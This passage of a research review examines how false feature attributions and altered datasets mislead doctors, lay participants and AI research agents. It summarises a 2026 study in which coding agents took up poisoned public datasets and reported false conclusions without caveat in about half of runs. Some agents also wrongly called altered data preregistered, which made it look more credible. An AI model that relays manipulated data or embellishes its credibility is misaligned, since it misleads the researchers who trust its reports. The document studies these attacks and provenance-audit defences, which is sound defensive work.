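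This second method would have trouble detecting that a single gene had been hidden, because it averages squared differences over all features. Squaring gives more weight to hiding one feature with a score of 2m, which adds 4m² to the sum, than to hiding two with scores of m, which adds 2m². But in a table of 15,000 genes, one moderately important gene would hardly change the average. Schneider and colleagues also prove that some consistent lies are undetectable to anyone who doesn't know the subject. For example, if a system always swaps the labels "cat" and "dog" and gives explanations to match, only someone who knows what a cat is can detect the error.

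### Experts and their expectations

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested people who did know the subject, law students familiar with bail decisions. They asked the students which features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. The students wanted it to ignore race and gender and to use previous jail terms and missed court dates. The team then built a classifier that did the opposite, and wrote three sets of if-then rules to explain it. Each set matched the classifier's output for 97% to 99% of defendants. In all, 41 students saw either the classifier or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

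| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Second explanation | Included | Included | 10% |
| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the gap between descriptions with and without race and gender is much too large to be due to chance. The misleading rules closely matched the classifier because other features carried enough information to replace race and gender, just as gene B can replace an identical gene A. An explanation can therefore reproduce a model's predictions almost perfectly and still use the wrong features.

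Expertise didn't protect these students, because the misleading rules were designed to meet their expectations. Similarly, a cancer researcher may trust a ranking that contains several well-known cancer genes, so an attacker could leave those in place and add one false gene. Being able to question the model seemed to help. Of six other students who could ask for separate rules for defendants of different races or genders, only one trusted the classifier.

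These explanations were rules rather than attribution scores. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) came closer to an explanation attack on professionals. Its system recommends insulin doses and gives Shapley-type scores for individual features and pairs of features. Eight doctors chose doses for 40 cases. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the recommended dose, and 0.89 with the dose and its explanation, although the improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

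For ten cases, the team then kept the AI's dose but secretly shuffled the scores among the features. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for the four junior doctors. False scores can therefore affect professional decisions even when the model's output is unchanged. It is hard to say by how much, and not only because the experiment was small:

- Experts had checked that the shuffled explanations did not match any plausible clinical situation. An attacker would want plausible ones, which senior doctors might not resist so well.
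- The measure of benefit combined the accuracy of the dose with the doctor's confidence. A doctor who saw nonsense and sensibly became less confident could have lowered it.

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) studied explanations with errors that the model itself had produced. They asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge 80 chest X-rays each, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists had rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. Highly rated explanations misled participants into accepting wrong advice, and poorly rated explanations made them less accurate when the advice was right. The second effect matters for discovery too, because a poor explanation may lead a scientist to abandon a real finding.

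Accurate explanations don't reliably warn readers about a bad model either. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised trial in which hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. Advice from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 percentage points without an explanation and by 9.1 points with one, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of these explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density. If clinicians pay this little attention to explanations, false ones may also do less harm than the attack papers assume. But a scientist who uses a model to rank features can't ignore the explanation, because it is the result they are looking for.

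Surveys of trust are less informative. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports based on SHAP increase trust in a model's prediction. The reports were genuine, so the result doesn't show whether false reports would increase trust as much. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found that explanations raised clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. Clinicians' behaviour can also differ from the views they report. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites earlier work in which clinicians reported scepticism about AI advice but relied on it anyway.

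### What lay participants can show about researchers

Expertise seems to help when readers already know roughly what the answer should be. Fan and colleagues' participants were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they relied on their own knowledge, and He and colleagues' senior doctors coped better with shuffled scores. A biologist looking for an unknown biomarker doesn't know roughly what to expect, so a member of the public doing an unfamiliar task may be a better stand-in for the biologist than a doctor choosing a familiar dose.

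Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used a task of this kind. They generated artificial time series and a simulated classifier, so they knew exactly which part of each series determined the classification. Each of 200 participants saw highlights that resembled an attribution map and overlapped with the correct part at a single level, either 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the classifier's decision in 20 more rounds. Their predictions were less accurate at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants did well.

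Two of the exploratory results are more worrying for science. Participants' ratings of their own understanding tracked their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct, so people given faulty explanations were poor judges of how well they understood the classifier. Some participants predicted the classifier's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used. A scientist who made the same mistake could publish the wrong mechanism even with a useful model.

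Unlike these participants, researchers can ask for the data, retrain the model or consult a colleague, and they have more time than someone answering an online survey. None of the experiments measured how often researchers would make these checks when a ranking looked convincing.

### Altered datasets and AI research agents

AI agents now do some of this reading. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested what happens when an agent searches for data online and an altered dataset is among the results. In their scenario, the scientist is honest and the attacker has no access to the agent. The attacker changes a copy of a public dataset to support a false conclusion, writes misleading documentation for it, and uploads both to a data-sharing site. To avoid spreading false data, the team kept the altered copies in private repositories that looked public to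 the agents.

The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (running Gemini 3.1 Pro). They researched five topics:

- immigration and fertility rates in Europe
- discrimination in hiring
- race and traffic stops in Philadelphia
- the safety of self-driving cars
- the effect of generative AI on people's motivation

For each topic, the team made one altered dataset that contradicted what the original data supported and another that exaggerated it. Each research request had three versions, ranging from a single neutral sentence to a detailed call for critical analysis. None of them mentioned a dataset, and the person who wrote them did not alter the data. The team ran every combination five times, for a total of 450 runs.

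The agents downloaded the altered dataset in 84.22% of runs. In 49.56% of all runs, the final report included statistics or conclusions based on it without any caveat. This share was 62.0% for Gemini, 55.3% for Claude and 31.3% for Codex. The agents flagged a problem in 27 runs (6%), and in 23 of those they attributed it to error rather than manipulation. Alterations in either direction succeeded about equally often, so the agents were not simply accepting results that matched what they already believed.

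False conclusions appeared in 61.33% of runs with the neutral request and 26.67% of runs with the request for critical analysis. Much of this improvement was luck, because some agents either did not find the altered dataset or did not download it. Agents flagged the alteration in 3.33% of runs with the neutral request and 6.0% with the critical one, a difference that could be chance.

Some agents made the false data look more credible than the attacker had. One wrongly reported that the altered dataset was preregistered. Others cited real literature to explain surprising results, or questioned the original dataset's methods because of criticisms in the false documentation. An agent that also found the genuine data could therefore still reach a wrong conclusion.

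The rates might differ in biology. All five topics are social or technical questions without a firm consensus, and Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that agents may have stronger expectations in medicine or natural science. But an altered gene-expression table may be harder to recognise than an implausible accident rate. The team also told the agents to use its own search tool before looking elsewhere online, which may have made the altered data easier to find. Another language model scored the runs, and its scores agreed well with a person's on a 10% sample.

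### Provenance audits

A provenance audit checks, before analysis, where a dataset came from and whether it can be trusted. Gyevnár and colleagues tested one in a second set of 450 runs, all with the neutral request. A third of the runs had no protection. In another third, the instructions described the agent as an honest, rigorous and critical scientist. The last third added a five-part audit: look for credible papers that use the dataset, check signs of popularity such as downloads, look for statistical anomalies, compare the dataset with related ones, and consider whether somebody has manipulated it.

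| Instructions | Agent used the altered data | Altered findings reached the report, with or without a caveat | Agent flagged a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 86.0% | 77.33% | 8.0% |
| Sceptical persona | 80.7% | 55.33% | 30.67% |
| Persona and provenance audit | 40.0% | 8.67% | 77.33% |

Under the persona, 16.67% of runs reported altered findings without a caveat, compared with none of the 150 runs under the audit. This is an impressive result for a change in instructions, although it is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%. Altered findings reached the report in 8.67% of audited runs, but each time the agent added a caveat or noted a problem. Under the audit, the agent also recommended against using genuine datasets three times, each time because the data contained real anomalies.

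Comparison with related datasets was the best predictor of whether an agent rated the altered data as high-risk, followed by statistical anomalies. But the agents based that rating on the five checks, so this mainly shows how they weighed the checks, not which check detects manipulation best. Detection rose to 72% with the persona and 96% with the audit when the team counted an alteration as detected if any of the three agents flagged it.

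A determined attacker could probably produce altered datasets that are harder for the audit to detect than these were. Popularity is easy to fake, and comparison with related datasets fails if the attacker has altered those too, or if the measurements are so new that no related datasets exist. Gyevnár and colleagues acknowledge that several attacks at once might require stronger defences. A laboratory can avoid some of these problems by getting data directly from the group that collected them.

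### An agent that trains a model and interprets it

Gyevnár and colleagues altered data and measured the resulting conclusions. They did not attack feature attributions, so their 49.56% figure does not estimate how often an agent would believe a manipulated SHAP ranking.

The study does suggest how a single agent that finds the data, trains a model and interprets its features could be misled. If somebody has added false patient records in which the expression of an irrelevant gene rises with the disease, SHAP will correctly rank that gene highly. The agent might then treat the gene's association with the disease and its SHAP score as two pieces of evidence, although both come from the same false records. It might also propose a plausible biological mechanism, since agents readily used real literature to explain surprising results.

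A provenance audit could catch the false patients, but it would help much less if the data were genuine and somebody had altered the model or chosen a misleading background sample. The agent would then have to retrain the model, draw new background samples or remove the top-ranked genes to see whether the predictions get worse. An agent can do this faster than a person, and the audit results suggest that it may do such checks well when told to. We don't know whether it would do them without being told, and agents that search selectively for striking results might have a reason not to.

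An experiment could test this with simulated gene-expression data, where the researchers know which genes matter. Each agent would receive a research question, data and a trained model, and return a shortlist of ten genes for the laboratory. The materials would come in four versions: one untouched, one with false training records, one with a biased background sample, and one with a model fine-tuned to give false scores. All agents would receive ordinary instructions, and half would also receive a list of checks on the data, the model and the attribution.

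The main outcome would be how often one irrelevant gene, chosen in advance, appears on the shortlist without a caveat. The untouched version is essential because, in simulations, unmanipulated rankings also contain many irrelevant genes. It would also show how often agents raise false alarms. About 55 runs per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the main outcome from 50% to 25%. The eight conditions would therefore need 440 runs, about as many as each set in Gyevnár and colleagues' study.

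Biologists could do the same task with the same materials. Some would receive only the finished ranking, as readers of a paper do, and others could rerun the model. This would test the suggestion from the six law students that people are harder to mislead when they can query a model themselves.
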